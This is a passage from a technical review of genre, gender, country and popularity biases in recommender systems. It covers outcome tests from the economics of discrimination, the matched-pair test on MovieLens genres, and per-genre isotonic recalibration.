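Recall is lowest for the users with niche tastes partly because they had rated the most films. They therefore had more films in the test set, and a list of ten could hold a smaller share of them. Precision doesn't have this problem, and it is also lowest for the niche group.

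Kowald and colleagues found no particular differences between genres in rating error or popularity lift. Only the genre mismatch varied, most clearly for hentai (pornographic anime), which interested many users in the niche group but relatively few in the other two. The niche group's recommendations under-represented it, which fits the account of truncation and minority tastes.

The method for finding such genres is imprecise, though. Kowald and colleagues assigned each user's total mismatch to every genre in that user's history, then averaged by genre. If a user watches hentai and comedy but is recommended too little hentai, comedy gets the same mismatch score from that user as hentai does. A genre can therefore stand out because its fans get poorly matched recommendations in some other genre. The researchers also rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the differences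 are. Their finding about hentai is more convincing because they also knew who watched it.

### Men's and women's genres

More recent work on film genres mostly compares men with women. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, measured how far the genre mixes of men's and women's top-50 lists differ. They counted a film with two genres as half a film in each. They then took the absolute difference between each genre's average share of men's lists and its average share of women's, and added up these differences across genres.

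Half of this total is the proportion of places that would have to change genre for the two mixes to match. A total of 0.18 therefore means about 9 per cent, or four or five places in a list of 50.

| Model | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | NDCG, MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbourhood | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.152 |
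| VAE-CF (a neural model) | 0.019 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| NeuMF (neural matrix factorisation) | 0.172 | 0.310 | 0.134 |

Women's lists had more romance and men's had more action. Kheya and colleagues conclude that the models discriminate, and that matrix factorisation and NeuMF are especially prone to picking up stereotypes.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because men and women on MovieLens watch different films. The figures should be compared with users' own choices, and another paper, *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, has some data on these. It uses the six genres that Zhu and colleagues chose, but includes only films with exactly one of the six labels. It gives each genre's share of the films that users rated in the last fifth of their histories.

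| Genre | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 40% | 28% |
| Children's | 15% | 12% |
| Science fiction | 14% | 19% |
| Crime | 12% | 15% |
| Horror | 11% | 15% |
| Adventure | 8% | 11% |

These differences add up to 0.30, which is more than the 0.178 for matrix factorisation and about the same as the 0.310 for NeuMF. The comparison is rough because Kheya and colleagues used all 18 MovieLens genres and divided each film among its genres, which probably makes the sexes look more alike. Still, an accurate recommender would produce a gap between men's and women's lists here, and there is no sign in the available figures that plain factorisation exaggerates it.

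The neighbourhood methods in the table look fair because they recommend poorly. The user-based method has a tiny gap, but its NDCG is only 0.018, so it hardly matched anyone's taste. The gaps are much larger on MovieLens 1M than on the smaller MovieLens 100K, and the cause may be similar. Kheya and colleagues suggest that a model, or at least VAE-CF, needs enough data before it can learn gendered preferences.

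Comparing the quality of recommendations would measure unfairness more directly than comparing their genres. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* does this by splitting each user's NDCG into one part per genre and comparing the parts for men and women. Its baselines include a factorisation model trained with the BPR loss.

The paper acknowledges that the split is flawed because it divides every genre's contribution by the best possible score for the user's whole list. Even if a model achieved half of the best possible score for everyone in every genre, romance would contribute about 0.20 for women and 0.14 for men because women watch more of it. The paper outlines an alternative that includes only users interested in a genre and divides by the best possible score within that genre, but its experiments use the original split.

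A simulation in the same paper avoids this ambiguity because the simulated men and women have the same interests. It models 8,000 users of a job site with 300 vacancies in managerial, administrative and other work. The researchers deleted some of the women's recorded interest in managerial jobs and the same proportion of the men's interest in administrative jobs, then trained ranking models on SVD embeddings of the remaining data.

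The overall quality of recommendations stayed about equal for men and women because two errors cancelled out. As the researchers deleted more records, the models did worse for women looking for managerial jobs and for men looking for administrative ones. The same could happen with film genres if, for example, men watch romance films but don't rate them.

### Country of origin

Grouping items by country gives less consistent results than grouping them by genre. Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, labelled music, films and Amazon products with their countries of origin. They called the top tenth of countries by number of interactions over-represented, and drew the under-represented group from the second-lowest quarter. In the Last.fm data, the over-represented countries were the United States, the United Kingdom,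 Canada and France, and the under-represented ones were the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Poland and Norway.

They then compared the two groups' average ranks in lists of 100 items. A lower number is better, and a random order would give about 50.

| Model | Last.fm, over-represented | Last.fm, under-represented | MovieLens, over-represented | MovieLens, under-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorisation | 49.8 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
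| ACF | 43.5 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 50.9 |
| ProtoMF | 44.3 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 48.7 |

ProtoMF is a factorisation model that describes each user and item by its similarity to prototypes, which represent typical users and items. ACF uses similar reference points called anchors. On Last.fm, both models rank music from the dominant countries above music from other countries, by about seven places under ProtoMF and more than ten under ACF. In a plot of ProtoMF's item embeddings, the prototypes cluster around American items, so items from smaller countries are far from any prototype.

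On MovieLens, the same two models ranked the under-represented countries slightly higher. For musical instruments on Amazon, ProtoMF favoured countries such as Nepal and Vietnam (average place 47.0) over China and the United States (50.0). For beauty products, the dominant countries led by less than one place. A model's bias towards dominant countries on one service therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another.

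Plain matrix factorisation shows almost no gap on either service, but on Last.fm it performed very poorly, putting a user's held-out item in the top ten only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ProtoMF. Its even treatment of countries may be another case of a weak model that looks fair because it ranks close to random. The small gap on MovieLens, where its hit rate was 45 per cent, is better evidence of even treatment.

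Missing data limit all of these results. Moradi and colleagues filtered the Last.fm data, partly to keep only items with a known country, which left 63,000 of the original 4 million items. Obscure music is probably the hardest to label. The comparison also leaves out the countries with the fewest interactions, where any bias could well be strongest.

In the simulation by Lesota and colleagues, BPR also caused only a small loss of local music. Neither study suggests that plain factorisation discriminates heavily by country, but neither rules out larger effects in more elaborate models.

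### Recommendations that are not popular enough

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) found that recommendations were not popular enough for the average user on MovieLens, whereas most work on popularity bias assumes they are too popular. Its model, SASRec, scores each item by the inner product of a user embedding and an item embedding, as a factorisation model does. It is not matrix factorisation, because it produces the user embedding with a transformer, a kind of neural network, which takes into account the order of the items in the user's history.

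Popularity lift compares two averages, so one blockbuster can change it a lot. Schirmer and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. For a user u and a level τ between 0 and 1, they find the popularity s(τ) below which a share τ of the user's recommendations fall. They then calculate the share of the user's history H that is no more popular than that:

τ̂ = (number of items in H with popularity ≤ s(τ)) / (number of items in H)

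If the recommendations match a user's taste for popularity, τ̂ equals τ at every level. Suppose half of a user's recommended films have fewer than 500 ratings. The recommendations are too popular for this user if 70 per cent of the films in the history have fewer than 500 ratings, and too obscure if only 30 per cent do.

On MovieLens 1M, MovieLens 20M and the beer-review site RateBeer, τ̂ averaged about 0.45 at τ = 0.5, so the recommendations were slightly less popular than what people had chosen before. The shortfall was largest among the more popular recommendations. The most obscure recommendations differed little from past choices or were slightly too popular, so the recommendations covered too narrow a range of popularity. On check-ins from Foursquare users in Tokyo, the average user's recommendations were about as popular as their past choices.

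This seems to contradict Kowald's positive popularity lifts on MovieLens, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. For example, Kowald used the top ten films, while Schirmer and colleagues measured misalignment over the top 100, which reaches further into the catalogue. SASRec may also have a weaker popularity bias than non-negative matrix factorisation. Separating these explanations would require a factorisation model in the same test.

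An average near the right value can hide errors for individual users, and Schirmer and colleagues designed their correction, SPREE, for that problem. They fed SASRec artificial histories made up entirely of popular items or entirely of obscure ones, and took the difference between the average internal states that resulted. This gave a direction v that points from popular to obscure. For a real user with internal state x, SPREE changes the state to

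x + λ·f(x)·v

where λ sets the overall strength and f(x) is a prediction, between −0.5 and 0.5, of how much too popular the user's recommendations are. A negative prediction moves the user towards popular items. The model needs no retraining.

The misalignment score averages (τ − τ̂)² over several levels and then over users. At the strongest setting that lowered NDCG by no more than 10 per cent, SPREE reduced misalignment by 16 per cent on MovieLens 1M, 9 per cent on MovieLens 20M and RateBeer, and 4 per cent on Foursquare. Pushing every user towards obscure items by the same amount instead more than doubled misalignment on MovieLens 1M and Foursquare, but reduced it by 10 per cent on MovieLens 20M.

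The sizes of these changes are less certain than their directions. The published misalignment for MovieLens 20M before correction is 0.418, but with the eleven levels used for the curves, the formula can't give more than 0.35.

Ranking all popular films lower is a risky way to help neglected genres such as documentaries or horror. Many users already get fewer popular films than they would choose, so their lists would get worse, and the films that move up might not belong to a neglected genre.

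### Results by group

"Favoured" here means that a model shows or finds a group's items more readily. It does not mean that the model overvalues them, because none of the measures in this table compares items with equal scores.

| Group | Model | Measure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction and horror films | BPR | Top-five chance and recall | Science fiction favoured | Zhu and colleagues |
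| New American and Chinese restaurants | BPR | Top-five chance and recall | New American favoured | Zhu and colleagues |
| Pet and office products | BPR | Top-five chance and recall | Pet products favoured, despite fewer purchases per item | Zhu and colleagues |
| Action and romance films | BiasedMF, SVD++ | Genre share compared with users' ratings | Lean towards action weakened | Lin, Mobasher and colleagues |
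| Action and romance films | WRMF | Genre share compared with users' ratings | Overall lean about the same | Lin, Mobasher and colleagues |
| Action and romance films | Neighbourhood methods | Genre share compared with users' ratings | Lean towards action amplified | Lin, Mobasher and colleagues |
| Hentai, among users with niche tastes | Non-negative matrix factorisation | Genre mismatch | Under-recommended | Kowald and colleagues |
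| Film genres, men compared with women | Matrix factorisation, NeuMF | Genre shares of the top 50 | More romance for women, more action for men | Kheya and colleagues |
| Music from dominant countries | Plain matrix factorisation | Average place in lists of 100 | Almost no difference | Moradi and colleagues |
| Music from dominant countries | ProtoMF | Average place in lists of 100 | Favoured by about seven places | Moradi and colleagues |
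| Films from dominant countries | ProtoMF | Average place in lists of 100 | Behind by about one place | Moradi and colleagues |
| Popular films | SASRec (not factorisation) | Popularity compared with users' histories | Slightly under-recommended | Schirmer and colleagues |

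## Comparing items with equal scores: the matched-pair test on film genres

A genre can get few places in people's recommendation lists even when its scores are too high. To find out whether a model scores a genre too low, an analyst has to compare films with about the same score. The method comes from the economics of discrimination, where researchers try to work out whether a bank turns down more applicants from one group because it is prejudiced or because fewer of them would repay.

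### Becker's outcome test

In his *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Gary Becker (1993) criticised studies that compare how often banks approve minority and white mortgage applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. He argued that researchers should instead look at how profitable the loans turn out to be. A bank that discriminates against black applicants lends to marginally profitable white applicants but rejects equally good black applicants. The black applicants it accepts are then better prospects on average, so its loans to them should be more profitable.

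This outcome test requires researchers to know how the loans turned out, but not everything the bank knew about its applicants. In a recommender, a place near the top of the list corresponds to the loan, and the user's rating to the repayment. If the documentaries a service shows get higher ratings than the other films it shows, the service may be holding documentaries to a higher standard. A model that scores a genre too low has this effect even if nobody is prejudiced, because films in that genre must be better than others to get the same score.

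### Equal standards, unequal averages

Average outcomes can differ even when the standard is the same. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example from policing, where a low success rate is a warning sign because it suggests that officers search people on weak grounds. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, searches of white drivers succeed 75 per cent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 per cent. An analyst using the outcome test would suspect discrimination against black drivers, although the officers apply the same rule to everyone.

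Economists call this problem inframarginality. Only cases that barely pass a threshold show where it is, while an average also depends on how far the others exceed it. If a film service showed every film that a user would rate at four stars or more, it would apply one standard to all genres, yet its documentaries might average 4.6 stars and its comedies 4.2.

Averages can also hide a real difference in standards. In an example from Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, an algorithm scores one group of candidates correctly and another group 0.2 too low, and accepts everyone who scores at least 0.6. Candidates from the misjudged group therefore need a true chance of success of 0.8. The accepted candidates are:

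| Group | True chances of success | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 |
| Scored 0.2 too low | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 |

The averages are equal, so the outcome test detects no bias. Comparing the weakest accepted candidate in each group (0.6 against 0.8) reveals it.

An analyst who can't identify the marginal cases can consider the average outcome together with the acceptance rate. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that a bank is holding a group to a higher standard if the group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay more often. The proof requires that the group's share of applicants either always rise or always fall as the chance of repayment rises.

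The proof covers two cases. If the group has better prospects overall, equal treatment would give it a higher lending rate, so its lower rate shows that lenders held it to a higher standard. If it has worse prospects, equal treatment would leave its borrowers repaying less often, so their higher repayment rate shows the same thing.

An outsider could apply the combined test to a film service that reveals its lists but not its scores. However, documentaries might not meet the test's condition. Gaebler and Goel give a counterexample in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but that chance varies more widely in one group than in another. The bank lends to 38 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. Among borrowers, 67 per cent of the first group repay, against 62 per cent of the second, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. The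 same could happen with films if a typical user would love a few documentaries and dislike most of the rest.

### Testing at every score

Analysts who have the scores can compare marginal cases directly. A ranked list has no single cut-off, but a small change in an item's score can move it past its neighbour, so items at every score are marginal cases. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore require that items with the same score have the same average outcome in every group.

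They tested two algorithms at LinkedIn, the professional networking site. InstaJob notified members about new job postings, using a score that predicted whether they would apply and attract a recruiter's attention. Men did better than women with similar scores, so the algorithm was under-valuing men. In People You May Know, which recommends contacts, women did better than men with similar scores. (The paper also says that correcting the scores moved men up the list of contacts. That contradicts the finding, so one of the directions is probably a slip.)

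Yu and Saint-Jacques simulated a correction for InstaJob that sent the same number of notifications for each job but chose the candidates by corrected scores. The predicted outcome rose by almost 1 per cent. They note that the gain was small because the notifications reassigned to different candidates were the ones least likely to lead to anything.

The test takes people's reactions as given, so it detects only the errors that the model itself adds. If recruiters are prejudiced against women, a model that correctly predicts their behaviour passes. Similarly, if users give documentaries low ratings out of habit, the test treats those documentaries as worse films.

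### Ranked lists without scores

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, developed a test for auditors who can see each item's place, group and outcome but not its score. They call a ranker unbiased if it orders items to maximise the expected value of

Σ w(r)·Y(r)

where Y(r) is the outcome of the item in place r and the weights w(r) shrink down the list. NDCG has this form.

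Take all the lists in which an action film is in place a and a documentary is in some lower place b. If the documentaries did better on average, swapping the two films in all these lists would raise the expected total, because place a has more weight. An unbiased ranker would already have put them in the better order. For every arrangement of groups, it must therefore be true that

average of ( Y(a) − Y(b) ) ≥ 0 whenever a is above b

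The auditor only needs to check neighbouring places. If the film in place 3 is at least as good on average as the one in place 4, and that one is at least as good as the one in place 5, then the film in place 3 is also at least as good as the one in place 5. Roth and colleagues also prove that the auditor can't do better with this information, because whenever the inequalities hold, some unbiased ranker could have produced the data.

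The test can miss small biases because neighbouring films are not exactly tied. Suppose the ranker subtracts a penalty τ from every documentary's expected rating, and neighbouring films differ by d on average after the penalty. An action film just above a documentary is then better by d − τ on average, so the inequality fails only if τ is larger than d. If ten films are spread evenly over one star, neighbours are about 0.1 stars apart, and the test misses a penalty of 0.05. With 100 films, neighbours are about 0.01 stars apart, and the test clearly detects the same penalty.

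Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJob data for about 193,000 jobs, ranking up to 11 notified members for each job by score. When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten positions compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. Men ranked just above women also did better than those women. The researchers also had the scores themselves, which they did not use in the test, and examining them directly gave consistent results.

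The outcome of a real recommendation can depend on its place in the list, because people click more on what they see first. An item placed higher may therefore look better only because more people noticed it, unless auditors know the size of this effect from an experiment and correct for it.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) applied similar reasoning to music in *Playlisting Favorites*, which studied the order in which Spotify's curators placed songs on New Music Friday playlists in 2017. They define a platform as biased against a type of song if songs of that type achieve greater success than the curators' assessment implied. They found that the rankings favoured songs from independent labels, with some evidence that they also favoured music by women, although people in the industry had complained of the opposite biases. Human curators made these rankings, so the result does not carry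 over to collaborative filtering.

### Matched pairs

Korevaar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replace the inequality with an equality by comparing films with nearly equal scores. Such films should have nearly equal outcomes on average. If documentaries consistently have better outcomes than the films they nearly tie with, the documentaries' scores are too low.

The test compares films only within the same user's list. Suppose documentary fans rate films of every genre half a star higher than the model predicts. Across all users, documentaries that the model scores at 3.6 would then get higher ratings than other films with the same score, although no documentary is ranked wrongly in any user's list. Comparing two films for the same user removes this difference.

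For a group g and a threshold ε, the set of matched pairs contains every pair of items (i, j) in the same user's list for which

i is in g, j is not in g, and 0 ≤ s(j) − s(i) ≤ ε

where s is the score. The matched-pair gap is the average difference in outcome y over these pairs:

gap(g) = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ ( y(i) − y(j) )

Suppose one user's list contains these films, and ε is 0.05:

| Film | Score | User's rating |
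|---|---|---|
| Action film A | 3.62 | 4.0 |
| Action film B | 3.61 | 3.5 |
| Documentary | 3.60 | 4.5 |

The documentary forms a pair with each action film. It is rated 0.5 stars higher than film A and 1.0 higher than film B, so the gap is 0.75 and the documentary looks under-valued. A thriller with a score of 3.58 would not form a pair with the documentary, because only items outside the tested genre with equal or higher scores count. For the same reason, these three films provide no pairs for testing the action genre.

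This restriction biases the result slightly, because the outside item usually has the higher score and so should be slightly better. In the example, the action films lead by 0.02 and 0.01, so if each score equaled the film's expected rating, the gap would average −0.015 rather than zero. A small negative gap is therefore weak evidence that a model over-values a genre, and a positive gap is slightly stronger evidence of under-valuing than its size suggests.

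Korevaar and colleagues pool all users' pairs and take the average to get one figure for a whole service. A user with 40 pairs counts 40 times as much as a user with one, so the result describes heavy users best. But if every user's gap is positive, the pooled gap must be positive too, so the reversal that Prost and colleagues found when pooling items can't happen here.

Ideally, the test would compare only films with exactly equal scores, but exact ties are rare. A wider threshold for the score difference gives more pairs and less noise, but it also includes pairs whose order is justified by their scores. Korevaar and colleagues recommend sorting the pairs by score difference and using only as many of the closest pairs as are needed to detect a gap reliably. Another option is to estimate how the gap changes with the score difference and use the estimate for a difference of zero.

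Two films with close scores can still be several places apart in the list if many other films score between them. On a live service, the higher film might then get more clicks because of its position. Analysts can avoid most of this effect by comparing only films that are next to each other in the list. They can also include pairs in which the group's film ranks higher, which adds data and should offset some of the downward bias.

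The documentary in the example appears in both pairs, so if the user had given it 3.5 stars, both differences would have fallen by a full star. Treating overlapping pairs as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, so Korevaar and colleagues suggest variance formulas that account for shared items. They leave the best method to future work.

### From a gap to a better ranking

If a genre is under-valued, raising its scores should improve people's lists. Korevaar and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. If the service adds a bonus α to the score of every item in group g, the order within the group and the order among all other items stay the same. The only change is that items in g overtake outside items that led them by less than α. The pairs that swap places are the matched pairs for a threshold of α.

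In the example, a bonus of 0.03 lifts the documentary above both action films. With the usual NDCG weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the move consists of two swaps:

- Overtaking film B brings a gain of (0.63 − 0.5) × (4.5 − 3.5) = 0.13.
- Overtaking film A brings a gain of (1 − 0.63) × (4.5 − 4.0) = 0.18.

The films are now in the right order, and NDCG rises from 0.96 to 1. The proof breaks any such change into swaps like these. Each swap adds the difference in weight times the expected difference in outcome, so the total must rise if every expected difference is positive.

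The theorem assumes that the expected gap is positive at every threshold smaller than α. A positive gap at one threshold is not enough. For example, documentaries might do badly against films scored 0.01 higher and well against films scored 0.04 higher. The gap at 0.05 could then be positive, but a bonus of 0.02 would make the lists worse.

It also assumes that the difference in outcome depends only on the difference in scores, and not on the user, the film or the place in the list. This holds if, for example, the model scores every documentary too low by the same amount. It fails if the model over-values documentaries near the top of the list and under-values the many documentaries further down. The average gap may then be positive, but a bonus could still lower NDCG because mistakes near the top count for more.

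The assumption is doubtful for a mean-filled SVD, whose errors should vary from one documentary to another. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement.

### The MovieLens test

Korevaar and colleagues trained their 64-factor, mean-filled SVD on the earliest 80 per cent of MovieLens ratings. They then ranked the films that each user rated in the final 20 per cent. They left out users and films missing from the training data because the SVD would have given all unseen cases the same score, creating many meaningless ties.

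They compared each genre with all other films, setting the threshold at the first percentile of score differences. They then repeated the test twice for each genre, once after raising its scores by a third of the standard deviation of all scores ("boosted") and once after lowering them by the same amount ("demoted"). The table gives the results for documentaries, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

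| Documentary scores | Matched-pair gap, in stars | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 0.006 ± 0.022 | 0.9592 ± 0.0008 |
| Unchanged | 0.278 ± 0.010 | 0.9590 ± 0.0009 |
| Demoted | 0.507 ± 0.006 | 0.9587 ± 0.0009 |

The original gap of 0.278 stars is equivalent to documentaries getting half a star more than their partners in 56 per cent of pairs and the same rating in the rest. The boost removed the gap almost exactly, so the model had been scoring documentaries about a third of a standard deviation too low.

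The intervals may be too narrow. Korevaar and colleagues bootstrapped them, repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data, but don't say whether they resampled users or pairs. Resampling pairs would ignore the overlap between them. Even so, the original gap's interval would have to be more than 25 times as wide to include zero.

Other genres had gaps in both directions. The paper names the direction for those whose NDCG changed significantly:

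| Genre | Direction | Significant change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Under-valued | None |
| Drama | Under-valued | Fell when demoted |
| Action | Over-valued | Fell when boosted |
| Adventure | Over-valued | Fell when boosted |
| Comedy | Over-valued | Fell when boosted |

For every genre, the gap was smallest after the boost and largest after the demotion. The same was true when Korevaar and colleagues used only neighbouring films, although the intervals were generally much wider. These results confirm that the measure responds to a known bias, but the check is not demanding. Boosted documentaries are paired with higher-scoring films than before, so the gap has to shrink if higher scores go with higher ratings at all.

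The changes in NDCG are more independent evidence because they measure the quality of the whole list. If a genre's scores were already right, both boosting and demoting it would lower NDCG, since either change would spoil a correct order. Boosting action, adventure and comedy lowered NDCG significantly, but demoting them did not, which supports the view that these genres were over-valued.

### Why NDCG hardly moved

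Documentaries appeared to be under-valued by more than a quarter of a star, but correcting for this raised the NDCG of people's lists by only 0.0002, far less than the margin of error. No boost or demotion of any genre improved NDCG significantly.

This is largely because NDCG can be high even when the order is poor. If a user gave five films 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 stars, listing them in random order produces an average NDCG of 0.94, and even reversing the right order produces 0.88. A baseline of 0.959 therefore leaves little room for improvement.

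Korevaar and colleagues add that changing one genre out of many affects only a small part of the average. If 2 per cent of users had a misplaced documentary, and correcting it raised NDCG by 0.02 for each of them, the average would rise by 0.0004, which is less than half the margin of error. They also mention the limited data and that the theorem's assumption about score differences may not hold.

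The size of the boost may also have mattered. Every genre received the same boost, a third of a standard deviation, which happened to fit documentaries. If a genre's scores are too low by only a sixth of a standard deviation, that boost overshoots. The genre's films then overtake about as many better films as worse ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

This does not apply to documentaries, and the boosted run supports one of the theorem's assumptions for them. After the boost, the near ties were pairs whose scores had been about a third of a standard deviation apart, and the two films in those pairs did equally well. At smaller distances documentaries probably did better, as the theorem requires. A real but tiny gain in NDCG would fit these results.

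Korevaar and colleagues tested for that gain by checking whether the confidence intervals for two versions of the ranking overlapped. Both versions rank the same films for the same users, so they share much of their uncertainty. Measuring the change for each user separately would be a better test, because it would remove that shared uncertainty and might reveal an effect that the published intervals don't show.

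### How far the genre gaps generalise

These results come from one simple model, and a model that doesn't fill empty cells with the mean could produce different gaps. Testing BPR would also require an outcome other than star ratings, because BPR predicts which films people choose.

The test covers an unusual set of users because it left out anyone missing from the training data. This exclusion implies that a single date separated training ratings from test ratings for all users. Because the typical MovieLens history spans less than a day, most people who rated films after that date had probably rated none before it. The test would then consist mainly of people who kept using the site or came back to it, and their tastes may differ from those of casual visitors.

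The matched-pair test also includes only films that people chose to watch and rate, so self-selection can distort the gap, just as it can distort signed error. The gap is more useful for ranking films a person is already considering than for recommending documentaries to everyone.

Genres overlap, too, so the over-valuation of action and of adventure may be largely the same finding. The gaps are also relative, because each genre's films are paired with films from all the other genres. If documentaries mostly formed pairs with over-valued comedies and action films, part of the 0.278 gap would come from errors in those films' scores. Korevaar and colleagues did not break the gap down by the partner's genre.

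They also did not test what causes the gaps. The model might undervalue little-watched films of any genre, or it might have dropped the layers that describe a taste for documentaries. An analyst could separate these explanations by matching films on popularity as well as score. If documentaries still did better than equally popular films with the same score, popularity alone could not explain the gap. No published study seems to have done this, and no later work seems to have used or critiqued the matched-pair test.

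## Whether recalibrating scores within each genre removes the gaps

Correcting the scores separately for each genre narrowed most of the matched-pair gaps on MovieLens, but most gaps remained and two widened. A genre's scores can be right on average across all users and still be too low in each person's list, because a ranking compares films for one user at a time.

### Isotonic regression

Korevaar and colleagues calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a curve from scores to outcomes. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. Sort the data by score and call the ratings y(1) to y(n). The method then chooses corrected scores m(1) to m(n) that minimise

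Σ ( y(k) − m(k) )², subject to m(1) ≤ m(2) ≤ … ≤ m(n)

A simple procedure solves this. It works up from the lowest score, and whenever a value is lower than the one before it, it replaces both with their average. Here it is on five invented pairs:

| Score | Rating | After one merger | Final corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
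| 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first two ratings rise from 3.0 to 4.0, so the procedure leaves them unchanged. The third rating, 3.5, is lower than 4.0, so the procedure merges them into a block with an average of 3.75. The fourth rating, 3.0, is lower than 3.75, so it joins the block, whose average drops to 3.5. That is still above the first rating and below the last, so the procedure stops.

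The result is a step function with three steps. The height of each step is the average of the ratings on it, so the scores are perfectly calibrated on the data used for fitting. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (Wüthrich and Ziegel, 2023) recommends the method partly because it has no settings to tune. The method assumes that higher scores go with better outcomes on average.

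A single recalibration curve for all films can do little about genre gaps, because it can create ties but never reverses the order of two films. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that fitting the curve by isotonic regression does not worsen the overall ordering. The ROC curve, which plots the share of good items above each cut-off against the share of bad ones, becomes its convex hull, which is never lower than the original curve.

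Using a separate curve for each genre can change the order of films from different genres. Suppose an action film scores 3.7 and a documentary scores 3.6. If the action curve lowers 3.7 to 3.6 and the documentary curve raises 3.6 to 3.9, the documentary moves above the action film.

DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, propose this kind of group-by-group calibration so that equal scores mean equal expected outcomes in every group. They point out that equal outcomes at equal scores are not enough by themselves. If a lender's model gave every man a default risk below 0.5 and every woman a risk above it, no man and woman would share a score, so the model would meet this condition whatever the real default rates were. Calibration prevents this by tying each group's scores to its actual outcomes.

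### The recalibrated MovieLens scores

The original SVD scores were not calibrated, but ratings rose roughly in line with them, as isotonic regression requires. To give calibration its best chance, Korevaar and colleagues fitted a curve for each genre on the same ratings they then used to measure the gaps, an approach they call unrealistic and overfitted. The table compares the result for documentaries with the original scores and with the fixed boost from the earlier test.

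| Documentary scores | Matched-pair gap, in stars | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.278 ± 0.010 | 0.9590 ± 0.0009 |
| Calibrated by genre | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.9595 ± 0.0008 |
| Boosted by a fixed amount | 0.006 ± 0.022 | 0.9592 ± 0.0008 |

Calibration removed about three quarters of the documentary gap, so most of it was ordinary miscalibration. The remaining gap of 0.066 is small, equivalent to half a star in 13 per cent of pairs, but it is well outside the margin of error, unlike the differences in NDCG.

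In most other genres, the gaps also shrank but did not reach zero. The gaps for musicals and thrillers grew. When Korevaar and colleagues compared only neighbouring films, calibration again made the gaps smaller, and just four genres still had statistically significant gaps. However, the intervals were wider in this comparison, so some real gaps could have gone undetected.

The curves in the main test were fitted to the same ratings used to evaluate them, so a lack of data can't explain the remaining gaps. A live service would have to fit its curves to past ratings and apply them to future ones, so calibration by genre would probably do worse, especially for genres with few ratings.

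### Calibrated on average, wrong in every list

Korevaar and colleagues constructed an example in which calibration can't help at all. A service has equal numbers of two kinds of user, u and v, and each user's list contains ten items of two types. Every item has a score s between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the chance that the item is relevant to the user. For scores below 0.5, the true chance is b × s, where b depends on the kind of user and the type of item. (For higher scores it is 1 − (2 − b)(1 − s), which keeps it from exceeding 1.) For items with a score of 0.4, the true chances are:

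| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users of kind u | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 | 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 |
| Users of kind v | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

Among items with the same score, type 1 items are better than type 2 items for both kinds of user, by 0.16 for u and 0.08 for v. Everyone's list therefore ranks type 1 items too low.

Now suppose that type 1 makes up one seventh of the items in u's lists and five sevenths of those in v's. The average outcomes at a score of 0.4 are then

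type 1: (1 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.36) / 6 = 0.40

type 2: (6 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.28) / 8 = 0.40

Both types are perfectly calibrated, and the same is true at every other score. A separate isotonic curve for each type would change nothing.

The averages don't show the problem because type 1 items appear mostly in the lists of v users, who find everything less relevant than the model predicts. These users' low outcomes cancel out the advantage that type 1 items have in every list. Prost and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they pooled exposure across users.

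The matched-pair test detects the problem because it compares items within a list. For every seven items with this score, u's lists contain 1 × 6 = 6 mixed pairs and v's contain 5 × 2 = 10. The gap is therefore (6 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.08)/16 = 0.11 in favour of type 1. When Korevaar and colleagues simulated the example and raised the scores of type 1 items, the gap fell to zero and NDCG rose, but the scores were no longer calibrated.

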